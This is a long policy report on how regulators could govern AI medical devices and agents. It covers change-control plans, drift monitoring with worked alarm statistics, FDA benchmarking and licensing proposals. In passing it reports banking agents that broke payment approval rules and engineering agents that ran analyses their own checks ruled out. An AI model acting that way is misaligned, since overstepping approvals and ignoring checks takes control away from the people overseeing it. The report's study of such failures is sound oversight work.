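Few makers use PCCPs. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University found PCCPs in 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Innolitics counted 30 among 295 clearances in 2025, or 10%. If the two counts are compatible, only 13 of the 499 devices authorised in 2023 and 2024 had a PCCP, or under 3%, so use is growing from a very low base.

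Dabek and colleagues also found that about 90% of the plans disclosed a list of modifications, 83% disclosed a protocol, and 72% disclosed all three parts and a plan for notifying users. Outsiders therefore can't tell which changes the FDA has allowed for roughly four of the 43 devices.

The researchers call the low numbers a possible "missed opportunity" and conclude that makers face unidentified barriers. One barrier may be that a company must plan future changes and design tests for them while still trying to launch the product. The count also leaves out failed attempts, because the FDA may authorise a device after the maker withdraws a deficient plan. Some makers may not expect to make significant changes.

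UpDoc, the insulin app built around language models, is one of the devices with a PCCP. The FDA reviewed and cleared the plan together with the app in December 2025. A device that uses language models can therefore have a PCCP, but the clearance alone doesn't show that UpDoc's plan lets the company replace the model.

### Changes fixed in advance in the EU and UK

The EU AI Act has a similar exception. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a "substantial modification" to a system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change doesn't require a new assessment if the provider defined it during the first one and described it in the technical documentation.

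The Act does not specify how detailed that description must be. EU device law has no direct equivalent of a substantial modification, and relies mainly on notified bodies and makers' quality systems to control changes. The insulin company could therefore qualify for the exception under the AI Act and still need its notified body to examine the same change under device law. The Act's high-risk duties will probably not apply to the dosing app until August 2028, so regulators have time to align the two sets of rules.

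UK device regulations do not yet provide for PCCPs, although the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports their use. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports a discussion in February 2026 about a tool that uses a language model to summarise patients' notes for clinicians. Participants thought a plan could probably cover refinements to the prompt, if the maker documented them and performance stayed within set limits. They thought it was riskier to switch to a different version of the foundation model, and expected such a change to fall outside a plan in most cases. They also felt that a plan should not include changes whose effects the maker cannot monitor.

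The report is not MHRA policy, but it deals more directly with language models than the FDA's guidance does. Its view of model replacement partly conflicts with another of the participants' conclusions, that the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its significance. In the dosing app, a one-line prompt change that stopped the model from confirming numbers could do more harm than a new model that still confirmed them. The better reason for caution about replacing a model is that a maker knows exactly what it changed in a prompt, but usually can't say how a vendor's new model differs from the old one.

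### A draft plan for replacing the foundation model

A PCCP is not permission for "unrestricted model replacement", as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* puts it. A restricted replacement has a better chance. Suppose the dosing app separates conversation from dosing, as UpDoc does, so its language model only fills in fields such as a glucose reading and its time. The company's plan might read as follows:

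- **Change:** The company may move to a later version of the same vendor's model, at most twice a year and for all patients. The model's task, the fields, the dosing code and the intended patients stay the same.
- **Test data:** Both versions process the same 1,000 conversations, each from a different patient and none seen by the developers. The company may adjust the prompt for the new model, but only by using other conversations.
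- **Accuracy:** The company must show with 95% confidence that the new version is no more than 2 percentage points less accurate than the current version, and than the original.
- **Dangerous errors:** The new version must correctly record the reading in all of 299 further conversations in which a patient reports very low glucose.
- **Release:** The company informs patients and doctors, and keeps the old version ready in case it has to switch back.
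- **Impact:** The main risk is a wrongly recorded number. Reading each number back to the patient and limiting each dose change both reduce it.

Suppose the company runs the accuracy test against the current version. The new version gets 18 conversations right that the current one got wrong, but gets 30 wrong that the current one got right. On the other 952, both are right or both are wrong. The observed loss is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 points, which looks comfortably within the margin. But another 1,000 conversations would give a somewhat different figure, so the company has to calculate how large the true loss could plausibly be:

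standard error = √(30 + 18 − 12²/1,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.69 points

upper bound = 1.2 + 1.645 × 0.69 ≈ 2.3 points

The multiplier 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound. Since a loss of 2.3 points is more than the plan allows, the update fails.

The plan requires the company to rule out an accuracy loss of more than 2 points before releasing the update, and the data do not do that. An ordinary two-sided significance test finds no significant difference between the versions at the 5% level, but this only means that the test could not rule out equal accuracy.

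Using the same conversations for both versions makes the test more precise. If the company had instead tested each version on its own 1,000 conversations, and the current version is right 95% of the time, the same observed loss would have given an upper bound of about 2.9 points. A larger test would also lower the bound, to just under 2 points with about 2,030 conversations and the same error rates, but the company has to choose the number of conversations beforehand, as in any acceptance test. Because the test is strict, a new version that is just as accurate as the current one would still fail roughly one time in nine if the two disagreed on about 48 conversations.

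The accuracy criterion weights all errors equally, so the plan has a separate criterion for low readings. If the figures were reversed, with 30 errors fixed and 18 added, the update would pass on accuracy even if one of the 18 turned a reading of 60 into 160.

The FDA might not accept this plan. Its guidance is written for makers that train their own models and can explain any change to the architecture, and the insulin company can do neither. The FDA also wants changes to be specific, but the company can't identify a model that the vendor hasn't built yet. To compensate, the draft tightly defines what the model does and how the company will test it. That argument is reasonable for a model that fills in fields but much weaker for one that chooses doses. The company should discuss the plan with FDA reviewers before it applies, as the FDA encourages makers to do.

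### Why the deviation agent does not need a PCCP

With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer can market a changed device without filing another application. The deviation agent is factory software and needs no certification, so the plant has no application to file and changes the agent under its own change control.

It can still borrow the format. The quality unit could approve a list of routine changes in advance, such as moving to the vendor's next model version, along with the tests and criteria for each. The plant would then run an agreed protocol for each new version instead of writing one under time pressure. The protocol should include a check that reviewers can still catch the new version's errors.

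An internal plan is easier to revise than a PCCP, and so easier to abuse. If a new version missed a 2-point margin, a manager could propose widening it to 2.5 points without asking the FDA. The quality unit should approve the margin before anyone sees the results and record every later revision. It should also exclude new uses, such as proposing severity classes, from the list of preapproved changes, because each needs its own validation.

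### When the vendor makes the change

All of this assumes that the company decides when its software changes. The FDA observed in 2024 that generative AI devices often rely on models that are meant to change rapidly, and may query models that are not medical devices. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that such a model can affect when a device refuses to answer and how it formats its output, while the device maker may have little access to information about the model. For instance, a stricter safety filter might stop the dosing app from responding to a patient who mentions taking too much insulin.

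If the vendor updates the model without notice, the company cannot run its protocol first. The change is then inconsistent with the plan, even if the new version would have passed every test. How the FDA would treat the company is unsettled. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks in its August discussion paper how makers should detect and evaluate such changes. For changes in general, it is considering options that range from a record in the maker's quality system to FDA authorisation beforehand.

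Pinning prevents most silent updates, but only until the vendor retires the pinned version. A PCCP lets the company move to a new model but doesn't keep the old one running. Suppose the company needs 12 weeks to test a replacement, review the results and release it. Three months' notice from the vendor is just enough if the replacement passes. If it fails, the company may have to file an ordinary application, which would take the FDA another 20 weeks at the 2025 median. The total would be 32 weeks, plus the time to prepare the application.

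The company should therefore negotiate these points before it builds the app. The contract could require the vendor to leave the named version unchanged, including its filters and standing instructions, and to give at least a year's notice before retiring it. The named version and its replacement should both stay available during the notice period, because the paired test needs answers from both to the same conversations. The company should also save the original version's answers, because it must still compare later versions with the original after the vendor retires it. A large vendor may refuse such terms to a small customer. The company could then run a downloadable model itself, or design the app so that patients can type in their readings if no acceptable model is available. Participants at the MHRA workshop warned that returning to a system without AI can be unrealistic once a health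 service has reorganised around the tool, but having patients type in their glucose readings would be a modest change.

The FDA's discussion paper also suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The vendor would send the FDA confidential information about its model, and with the vendor's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their applications. According to Innolitics, the file could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, and commitments to notify users of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that a file would not authorise the model for any use, and that each maker would still have to prove its own device safe and effective.

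Such a file could fill one gap in the draft plan, because the FDA could read about training and architecture that the insulin company can't describe. It would help the company less with its own work, because the company might never see the confidential contents and so couldn't use them to design tests. A promise of notice in the FDA's files would also be a poor substitute for one the company could enforce under a contract. Vendors may not bother to file, and the FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" in its question on the subject. The FDA has not addressed whether the paper's proposals would need new legal powers.

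### Prompts, tools, memory and retrieved documents

The draft plan works because the dosing app's model has one narrow task. An agent with a broader role might advise patients on insulin, meals and exercise, look up medical guidance, and remember earlier conversations. Its behaviour could change a lot even if the model stayed the same.

Prompts are the easiest of these to include in a plan, because the company writes them and can test each version before release. They need the same test as a new model, since some agents react strongly to small changes in wording. Tools vary more in how easily they fit in a plan. A tool that reads glucose from another brand of meter is much like the added smartphone camera in the FDA's skin example. A tool that orders insulin from a pharmacy would let the agent act without a person, and participants in the MHRA workshop thought that more automation was more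 likely to make a change significant. The company should expect to file a new application for that tool.

If the agent retrieves documents from a library of medical guidance that the company maintains, the company can update the library every quarter and test the agent with each edition. It can't do this if the agent searches the open web, where sources change every hour and there is never a fixed edition to test.

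Memory is the hardest to cover. An agent that remembers its conversations will come to behave differently for each patient. The FDA will consider plans for changes that happen automatically or differ between patients, and suggests that makers set boundaries for those changes. The company could do this if the memory held only a few fields, such as the patient's language and usual breakfast time, because it could test the extreme values of each. It can't set boundaries for free text. If a patient joked about doubling a dose, the agent might store the remark and act on it months later.

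These parts also interact. Three model versions, four prompts, three sets of tools and five editions of the library make 180 combinations, and testing each on 1,000 conversations would take 180,000 runs. The company should instead plan to freeze one complete combination for each release, test it as a whole, and compare it with the original release and the previous one.

A PCCP can therefore cover changes that the maker chooses and can test before they reach patients. Participants at the MHRA workshop took a similar view, and would rely on monitoring after release for shifts in performance that don't come from a change to the product. For an agent with a fixed task, a pinned model and a controlled library, a plan could cover most updates over several years. If an agent writes its own memory and searches the open web, a plan could still cover its upgrades, but much of the change in its behaviour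 would happen between upgrades. The FDA would have to accept that variation when it first authorised the device.

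## Monitoring performance after release

An agent's behaviour can change between upgrades even if nobody at the company modifies it. At the insulin-pen plant, operators might adopt new abbreviations, a new supplier's springs might fail in an unfamiliar way, or the vendor might adjust a safety filter without notice. Each of these can cause drift, a change over time in the inputs or in performance that weakens the original evidence, so the plant must keep checking whether its acceptance results still apply to the deviation agent it is running.

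### What to watch

Changes in the inputs can appear before errors do. The PIC/S draft of Annex 22 would have companies monitor whether inputs stay within the validated range. The plant could track how long the reports are, which lines they come from, and how often operators say the form doesn't list the faulty part. If labelling reports made up 10% of the validation set, a month with 900 reports should include about 90 from labelling, give or take 18, so 150 would need an explanation.

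That count doesn't show whether the agent handles the extra labelling reports well. It also doesn't detect changes in what familiar words mean. For example, if stiff dose buttons used to come from thick lubricant and now come from cracked springs, the reports will read much as before, and the agent will keep retrieving the old precedents, which are now the wrong ones.

The agent's logs record failed searches, timeouts and refused permissions, and ordinary code can count these every day. A tool that fails but returns a normal-looking answer is harder to notice. If the archive's index stopped updating in October, searches would still run without errors, but the agent would never find deviations recorded in November. Searching each morning for the most recently closed deviation would expose this fault.

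Overrides, the cases in which an engineer rejects or corrects the agent's draft, take no extra effort to collect but are easy to misread. Suppose the agent errs in 4% of reports and engineers catch 70% of the errors, so they override 2.8% of drafts. If the agent's error rate doubles to 8% while tired engineers catch only 35% of the errors, the override rate is still 2.8%. The plant should read the override rate alongside the share of planted errors that engineers catch.

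To catch unannounced model changes, the plant can rerun a fixed test set on a schedule, with the same reports, settings and copy of the archive each time. Innolitics asked the FDA in October 2024 whether nightly reruns would be enough to detect a cloud vendor changing a model. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, recommends that makers of some AI devices periodically repeat the tests from their original applications.

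If the agent's output is deterministic, any difference from the previous night's results means something has changed. Otherwise, the plant has to compare the number of failures with the usual range. An agent that normally fails about 6 of 300 cases and suddenly fails 18 has almost certainly changed. An update that causes failures in another 1% of cases would add only about three, which could look like normal variation until someone averages a week of runs. Because the test set never changes, the reruns can't detect anything new in the plant's own reports. The plant should keep this set separate from the unused test sets it is saving for acceptance tests.

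Engineers have to check a sample of the agent's outputs against the original records, because none of these signals measures how often it is wrong in current work. They should break down the results by line and site, since the failure at the packaging site didn't show in the overall figure. The plant receives about 210 reports a week, perhaps 20 of them from labelling. If the agent's error rate on labelling jumps from 2% to 30%, a random sample of 50 reports would include about five from labelling and one or two of the errors. If engineers instead checked all 20 labelling reports, they could expect to find six errors in the first week.

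### Working out an alarm rule

Suppose engineers check 50 of the agent's summaries each week and count those that omit or distort an important fact. At five minutes each, this takes about four hours. The error rate at validation was 2%, and the plant sets an alarm to sound at four or more errors in a week. If *p* is the true error rate, the chance of an alarm in any week is:

1 − [chance of 0, 1, 2 or 3 errors] = 1 − Σ C(50, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 0 to 3

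At 2%, the weekly chance of an alarm is 1.78%, so a false alarm sounds about once in 56 weeks. At 6%, the weekly chance is 35.3%, and the alarm takes 2.8 weeks on average to sound. The chance that it is still silent is 27% after three weeks and about 5% after seven.

The plant can choose a different compromise by changing the threshold or the sample.

| Weekly sample | Alarm at | Average time between false alarms (2% error rate) | Average wait if the rate is 4% | Average wait if the rate is 6% |
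|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 errors | 13 weeks | 3.1 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| 50 | 4 errors | 56 weeks | 7.2 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| 100 | 6 errors | 65 weeks | 4.7 weeks | 1.8 weeks |

Lowering the threshold to three gives faster warnings but causes four false alarms a year, and engineers who investigate too many false alarms may stop taking warnings seriously. Doubling the sample gives faster warnings and fewer false alarms, but takes another four hours a week.

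The rule has two weaknesses that the table doesn't show. The count restarts every Monday, so three errors a week for eight weeks would never trigger the alarm, even though that is 24 errors in 400 summaries, or 6%. A second alarm on the eight-week total would fix this, with a threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare. The table's figures are also correct only if the engineers who check the sample find every error. If they find 70%, a true rate of 6% would be measured as 4.2%, and the average wait would rise to more than six weeks. The plant should therefore insert known errors into this sample too.

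### What happens before the alarm sounds

At a 6% error rate, the agent produces about 12.6 faulty summaries a week, or 36 in the 2.8 weeks before the alarm, compared with 12 at the old rate. If the engineers who use the summaries catch 70% of the errors, they miss about 11 of the 36.

In the redesigned system, a faulty summary can mislead an investigator but does not release a batch, because the rule program sets the severity class and an engineer confirms it. For example, a summary might leave out that the same pump leaked in the spring, so the investigator blames a worn seal, replaces it and closes the case. The pump then underfills cartridges in the next batch. After a real alarm, the plant has to recheck every summary since the problem began, and its quality unit has to reconsider any batch whose release relied on one of them. The nightly reruns may show which night the model changed.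 If they do not, engineers have to work backwards through the summaries until errors become less frequent.

The same rule would do much worse on the company's dosing app. If patients have 2,000 conversations a day with the app and the company reviews 50 a week, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6% still takes 2.8 weeks to detect. In that time the app makes about 2,400 errors, instead of the 800 it would have made at 2%. Reading numbers back to patients and limiting each dose change should make most of these errors harmless, but some patients may still have taken the wrong dose. The delay in detection depends on how many outputs the company reviews, while the harm grows with the number of people using the app, so a sample that was adequate at launch may be too small a year later.

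The company should decide before release which events will suspend each system. Some should do so the first time they happen, such as the agent changing a record without permission, the vendor switching models without notice, or the app recording a dangerously low reading as a high one.

A weekly alarm is weaker evidence because it may be false. The plant can still suspend the agent the same day, since engineers already run their own archive searches and would lose little but time. They could then check the week's other 160 summaries in about 13 hours. They would expect about three errors at the old error rate and ten at the new one. Suspending the dosing app is harder to justify on a single alarm, because patients who lose their dose instructions are also at risk. The company could switch off only the conversation and have patients type in their readings while it investigates.

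### Accepting less evidence before release

Monitoring normally supplements the evidence a company gathers before release. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asked whether monitoring could replace some of that evidence. According to Innolitics, the FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring once the device is in use. Covington reads this as a sign that the FDA may be open to moving some assurance work to after release.

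The paper describes three kinds of monitoring. The manufacturer could repeat the original benchmark tests against the same thresholds, independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs, and somebody could watch for drift. The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do part of the work. Arnold & Porter explain that the FDA hasn't decided who would be responsible, and that its candidates are manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies.

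Innolitics argues for the exchange, though it has an interest in it because its clients are device makers. A pre-release study tests one version on one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring tests the version in use on the patients who use it, and can find failures that nobody predicted. The FDA has conceded part of this argument. Medical Device Network reported that when the agency asked for comments on real-world performance in September 2025, it noted that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions.

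Monitoring also seems to have an advantage in sample size. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the insulin company would need about 30,000 conversations. That would be a very large test before release, but patients would have that many conversations in 15 days.

However, widespread use produces much less evidence than one would expect from the number of conversations, because somebody has to recognise a failure when it happens. At 50 conversations a week, reviewers would need more than 11 years to read 30,000. A supervisory agent could read all of them, but the company would have to validate it first. Even if it wrongly flagged only 1% of good conversations, it would send people about 140 false alarms a week.

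Accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward also shifts risk from trial participants to the first patients. Trial participants know that they are testing something, and researchers watch them closely. The first patients to use a device released on thinner evidence may not know that the evidence is thin. The alarm calculation gives a rough idea of how many errors they could encounter before anyone reacts. The maker would usually do the monitoring, and it would lose revenue if it suspended the product.

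Lenz cautions that the FDA may need new powers to impose these controls. Current device rules require new verification after release when the design changes, but a generative device can drift without a design change. Earlier FDA guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allowed data collected after release to answer remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the FDA has been reluctant to use that option.

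The exchange is reasonable where errors are common enough to count, easy to recognise and reversible. The dosing app's clumsy explanations of meal timing would qualify. Errors in handling dangerously low readings would not, because they are rare and a patient may be unconscious before a reviewer opens the transcript. The FDA could require full evidence before release for rare, dangerous errors like these and accept less for common, reversible ones. This would be easier to defend than accepting one level of uncertainty for the whole device.

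### Responses to the FDA's proposal

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice conflicts.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, wants controls after release to be proportionate to a device's risk, without abrupt jumps between categories. That is compatible with the exchange but doesn't endorse it. The Chamber also asked the FDA to explain when "shadow-mode" evidence would be enough. In shadow mode, a device runs on live cases while its outputs stay hidden from anyone making decisions. Shadow mode would give the insulin company real conversations to review without exposing patients to the errors, so it may offer much of what supporters want from the exchange at far less risk, but it can't show how patients would react to the app's replies.

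Clinicians have focused on who should be responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to answer for safety and performance because those companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. In a press release, the American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight. ATA Action, a telehealth lobbying group, called for the same along with clear accountability, according to Targeted News Service.

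The providers' position makes sense for testing a model, but developers often lack the information needed for monitoring. The insulin company can see that its app recorded 160, while only the patient or the clinic may know that the meter showed 60. If providers leave monitoring to developers, providers will still have to send developers the outcomes.

The American Hospital Association, writing on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, had warned about the workload a year earlier in response to the FDA's September 2025 request (AHA, 2025). According to the trade magazine 24x7, it said monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive" and pointed to disparities between hospitals. A small rural hospital may have nobody who could review transcripts, so an exchange that relied on hospitals would protect patients unevenly.

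Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients also commented on the August paper. Public reporting does not yet show what patient groups think of the exchange, which is unfortunate because patients would bear the added uncertainty.

Some of the disagreement predates the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, January 2025) reported that the device lobby AdvaMed argued the FDA's existing powers before and after release were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology thought the FDA had to update its procedures.

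### What recalls and adverse event reports reveal

The exchange would work only if companies and regulators found faults after release. Their record with devices in general is mixed. A study in *JAMA*, summarised in RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, found that more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade later had serious recalls. No consistent characteristics would have identified the recalled devices in advance, and the researchers concluded that surveillance after release should be stronger.

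Supporters of the exchange can fairly cite this as evidence that review before release misses many problems, even in the devices that are reviewed the most. But it does not show that less review would be safe, since nobody knows how many more recalls there would have been. Recalls also come after patients have used the device.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Better testing before authorisation might have caught some of these early faults, which is a reason not to reduce that testing. The share of devices recalled, about 6%, is not evidence that AI devices are safer than the therapeutic devices in the other study, because most AI devices carry less risk to begin with and a company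 can recall a device only for a fault that someone has found.

Adverse event reports, which manufacturers and others send to the FDA when a device may have caused harm or malfunctioned, depend even more on somebody noticing a problem. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the existing system could not properly assess their safety and effectiveness. The system suits failures such as a pump that stops or a lead that breaks. If the dosing app turns 60 into 160, the patient may faint and the doctor may blame a skipped meal, so neither has any reason to file a report.

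At the FDA's November 2024 advisory committee meeting on generative AI, members suggested more active methods, including periodic review of chat transcripts and a central database of errors, according to RAPS. A reviewer who has both the transcript and the meter's data can find the wrong reading even if no one has complained. A central database could show that the same foundation model makes the same mistake in several companies' products. The FDA may end up with something weaker. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, expects the agency to rely heavily on companies to provide updates.

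### TEMPO and Limbic's therapy agent

The FDA is already trying a version of the exchange. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot for digital health devices that treat chronic conditions such as depression. The FDA can choose not to enforce some requirements for a participating device, including authorisation before sale, while the maker collects and reports data on how the device performs. The pilot runs alongside a Medicare programme that pays for improvements in patients' health.

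Limbic, which makes AI tools for mental health care, joined the pilot with a therapy agent called Unpacked. Its participation became public at about the same time as the FDA's discussion paper, and by late August 2026 Medicare patients with depression could use the agent, according to Innolitics. Limbic has a study in *Nature Medicine*, which Innolitics compares with the discussion paper as an early indication of the evidence agentic devices may need. The agent therefore had evidence beyond monitoring to support it when it entered the pilot. But a published study covers one version and one group of participants, and Limbic's patients in the pilot may be older or more seriously ill.

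Therapy is a hard test of the exchange because it is easier to count errors through monitoring than to measure benefit. People often start treatment when they feel worst, and many would improve somewhat without it. Suppose patients' scores on a 27-point depression scale fall by an average of five points over three months with the agent. If the scores of similar patients without it fall by four, the agent accounts for one point, and Limbic could not discover this by following only its own users. It would need a comparison group, which a trial before release would have provided.

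The most serious errors are also rare. If one conversation in 2,000 includes a sign of suicidal intent and the agent mishandles 5% of those, it makes that mistake once in 40,000 conversations. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations a week would find one about every 15 years. Limbic would have to review every conversation that software or a clinician flags as a possible crisis, then sample the unflagged ones to estimate how many crises were missed.

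Neither the FDA nor Limbic appears to have published monitoring results from the pilot yet. The most informative results would include how many conversations Limbic reviewed, how many errors of each type it found, how long each error took to find, and whether any error led Limbic to suspend the agent. Without those figures, improved depression scores would be little help in judging whether monitoring can make up for evidence that a company did not collect before release.

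## Whether an open-ended agent can be certified

The most ambitious version of the deviation agent would read a report, set the severity class, open the tasks and close the case without an engineer. Neither the draft European annex nor the US rules on the quality unit allow this, and no authority certifies factory software. If the rules changed and an authority offered to certify the agent, as the FDA clears medical devices, the authority would have to commit to a claim about what the agent will do.

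For the curing formula, that claim could cover every reading in the permitted range, and for UpDoc's fixed dosing code, it could cover every treatment plan the software accepts. No such claim can cover every case the agent might face, because its inputs are free text and its context is an archive that grows every day. If the agent can choose among five actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion (5²⁰) possible sequences of actions.

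The authority could still certify a narrower claim. It might certify that the agent handles a stated kind of work as well as the engineers do on average, that certain harmful actions are impossible whatever the agent reads, or that the plant will detect trouble and stop the agent in time. Patients who depend on the pens would also want a certified limit on how often the agent makes its worst mistakes, but that claim is the hardest to support. Medicine, the car industry and aviation each have a way of approving things that nobody can test completely.

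### Examining a device like a clinician

In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA says "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). The agency is considering a "competency-based" approach, in which a device would be tested with something like a board examination, then in conditions closer to practice, and again after release. The maker would test the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, because prompts, retrieval and guardrails can all change how a foundation model performs.

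The examination stage is called benchmarking, and it has ten elements, which Innolitics sets out from an appendix to the paper.

| Group | Element | What the tests would probe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising and escalating emergencies | Delay in escalating, false reassurance, and sending too many or too few people for urgent care |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to gradual drift in long conversations, without refusing legitimate requests |
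| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, missed diagnoses, settling on an answer too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
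| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording, encouraging over-reliance |
| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, reordered inputs, long conversations |
| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy |
| Agentic | Agentic competencies | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, stopping for a person before irreversible actions |

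According to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a maker would choose the elements that suit its device's use and risk. WSGR describes the agentic element as an addition that applies only to devices that act as agents.

That element would matter most for the deviation agent, and each part of it suggests a different test. A tester could examine planning by setting a task whose quickest solution breaks a limit, such as closing a duplicate report before anyone has confirmed the duplication. The tester could examine tool errors by making the archive search return no results for a fault known to have occurred twice, then seeing whether the agent searches again, reports a problem, or concludes that the fault is new. For irreversible actions, the tester could check that the agent always asks a person before it lifts a hold. Some of Rupawalla's banking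 agents would have failed that last test, because they broke the approval rules when they made payments.

The agentic element is also among the least developed. Covington notes that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA asks whether multi-step action, the use of external tools and fewer opportunities for human review call for extra evaluation. These are the central questions for this report, and the FDA has not answered them.

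### Five levels of clinical confirmation

A device that passes its benchmarks would go on to clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five approaches, which become more rigorous and expose patients to more risk as they go up:

1. Retrospective evaluation, in which the device processes inputs from past patients.
2. Shadow deployment on live cases, with the outputs hidden.
3. Standardised patient interactions, in which trained actors play patients.
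4. Clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge the device's work on real cases.
5. A prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

A device that converses or acts is hard to test at the lower levels. A recorded consultation contains answers only to the questions the doctor asked, so it can't show how the patient would have answered the device's questions. Shadow deployment has the same limitation. Actors can answer whatever the device asks, but they portray only illnesses that somebody thought to script. An agent's maker may therefore need upper-level tests sooner than the maker of an image classifier, even though the FDA says not every device needs a prospective study.

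The FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". If a clinician uses the device, the maker might test the two together. According to WSGR, the FDA also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would get without it, which could be a long wait or no care at all. A device that does worse than a specialist may still be much better for a patient than waiting three months to see one, so the choice of comparison could decide the outcome.

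### Proposals to license AI

The FDA drew on several journal articles that go further than it does. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in JAMA in April 2026 by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, proposes a licence. Bergman explained the scheme to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural health centre that has lost most of its doctors. An AI system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialty examination. It would then work under supervision at the centre, like a resident, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it performed well, it would get a licence for a defined scope in that setting, perhaps to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe alone. The licence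 would last a year or two, and a new federal office would run the licensing scheme.

Eric Bressman and colleagues had made a similar proposal in JAMA Internal Medicine in November 2025, with more detail on discipline. According to the comparison Penn LDI reproduces, digital boards could put a system on probation, require a patch, or suspend its licence. They would also keep a public database of disciplined models. Supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable for systems under restricted licences and for higher-risk functions. Developers would become liable as the system gained autonomy.

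Bakul Patel, who works on digital health regulation at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard offer a looser version, which they call "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism" (quoted in Craven, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, 2026). In a 2025 Nature Medicine article, Oscar Freyer and colleagues at Dresden University of Technology treat training-style qualification, in which a system gains autonomy only after it has performed safely, as a long-term option. They consider voluntary alternative pathways and adaptive regulation more realistic for now, according to TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025).

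The FDA has borrowed examination, supervised practice and re-examination from medical licensing, but not the licence itself, the licensing board or professional discipline. It may lack the power to go further. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. Utah already lets an AI system prescribe some drugs, though Bressman told Penn LDI that the legal position is "at minimum, unsettled" while a bill to permit this is pending in Congress.

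### What an examination takes for granted

An examination can be short because human candidates who have the harder skills nearly always have the easier ones. Somebody who can work out an insulin dose for a patient with kidney disease can almost certainly also notice that the patient has stopped answering, or that the chart belongs to somebody else, so nobody tests for those abilities. The questions on the US medical licensing examination were refined over decades of watching human candidates, and *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) finds "no compelling reason" to assume that they serve the same purpose for language models. Even so, 60% of the studies it reviewed tested models on benchmarks built from medical examinations.

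The quality-engineering benchmark by Peng and colleagues shows how the inference can fail. Some agents' own checks correctly ruled out certain analyses, but the agents ran them anyway. An examiner who asked those agents what a failed check meant would probably have passed them, whereas a human engineer who understood the result would rarely go ahead with the analysis.

Passing the human median also gives an authority little evidence once most candidate agents can do it. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the licensing examination in 2023, but nobody took that as a reason to let it see patients. Nearly all the useful evidence in Bergman's scheme would therefore come from the supervised period, which is a trial at one site. Bergman also insists on local validation, because a vendor's good results may not hold for a hospital's own patients. The packaging site's misapplied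 classifier supports that view.

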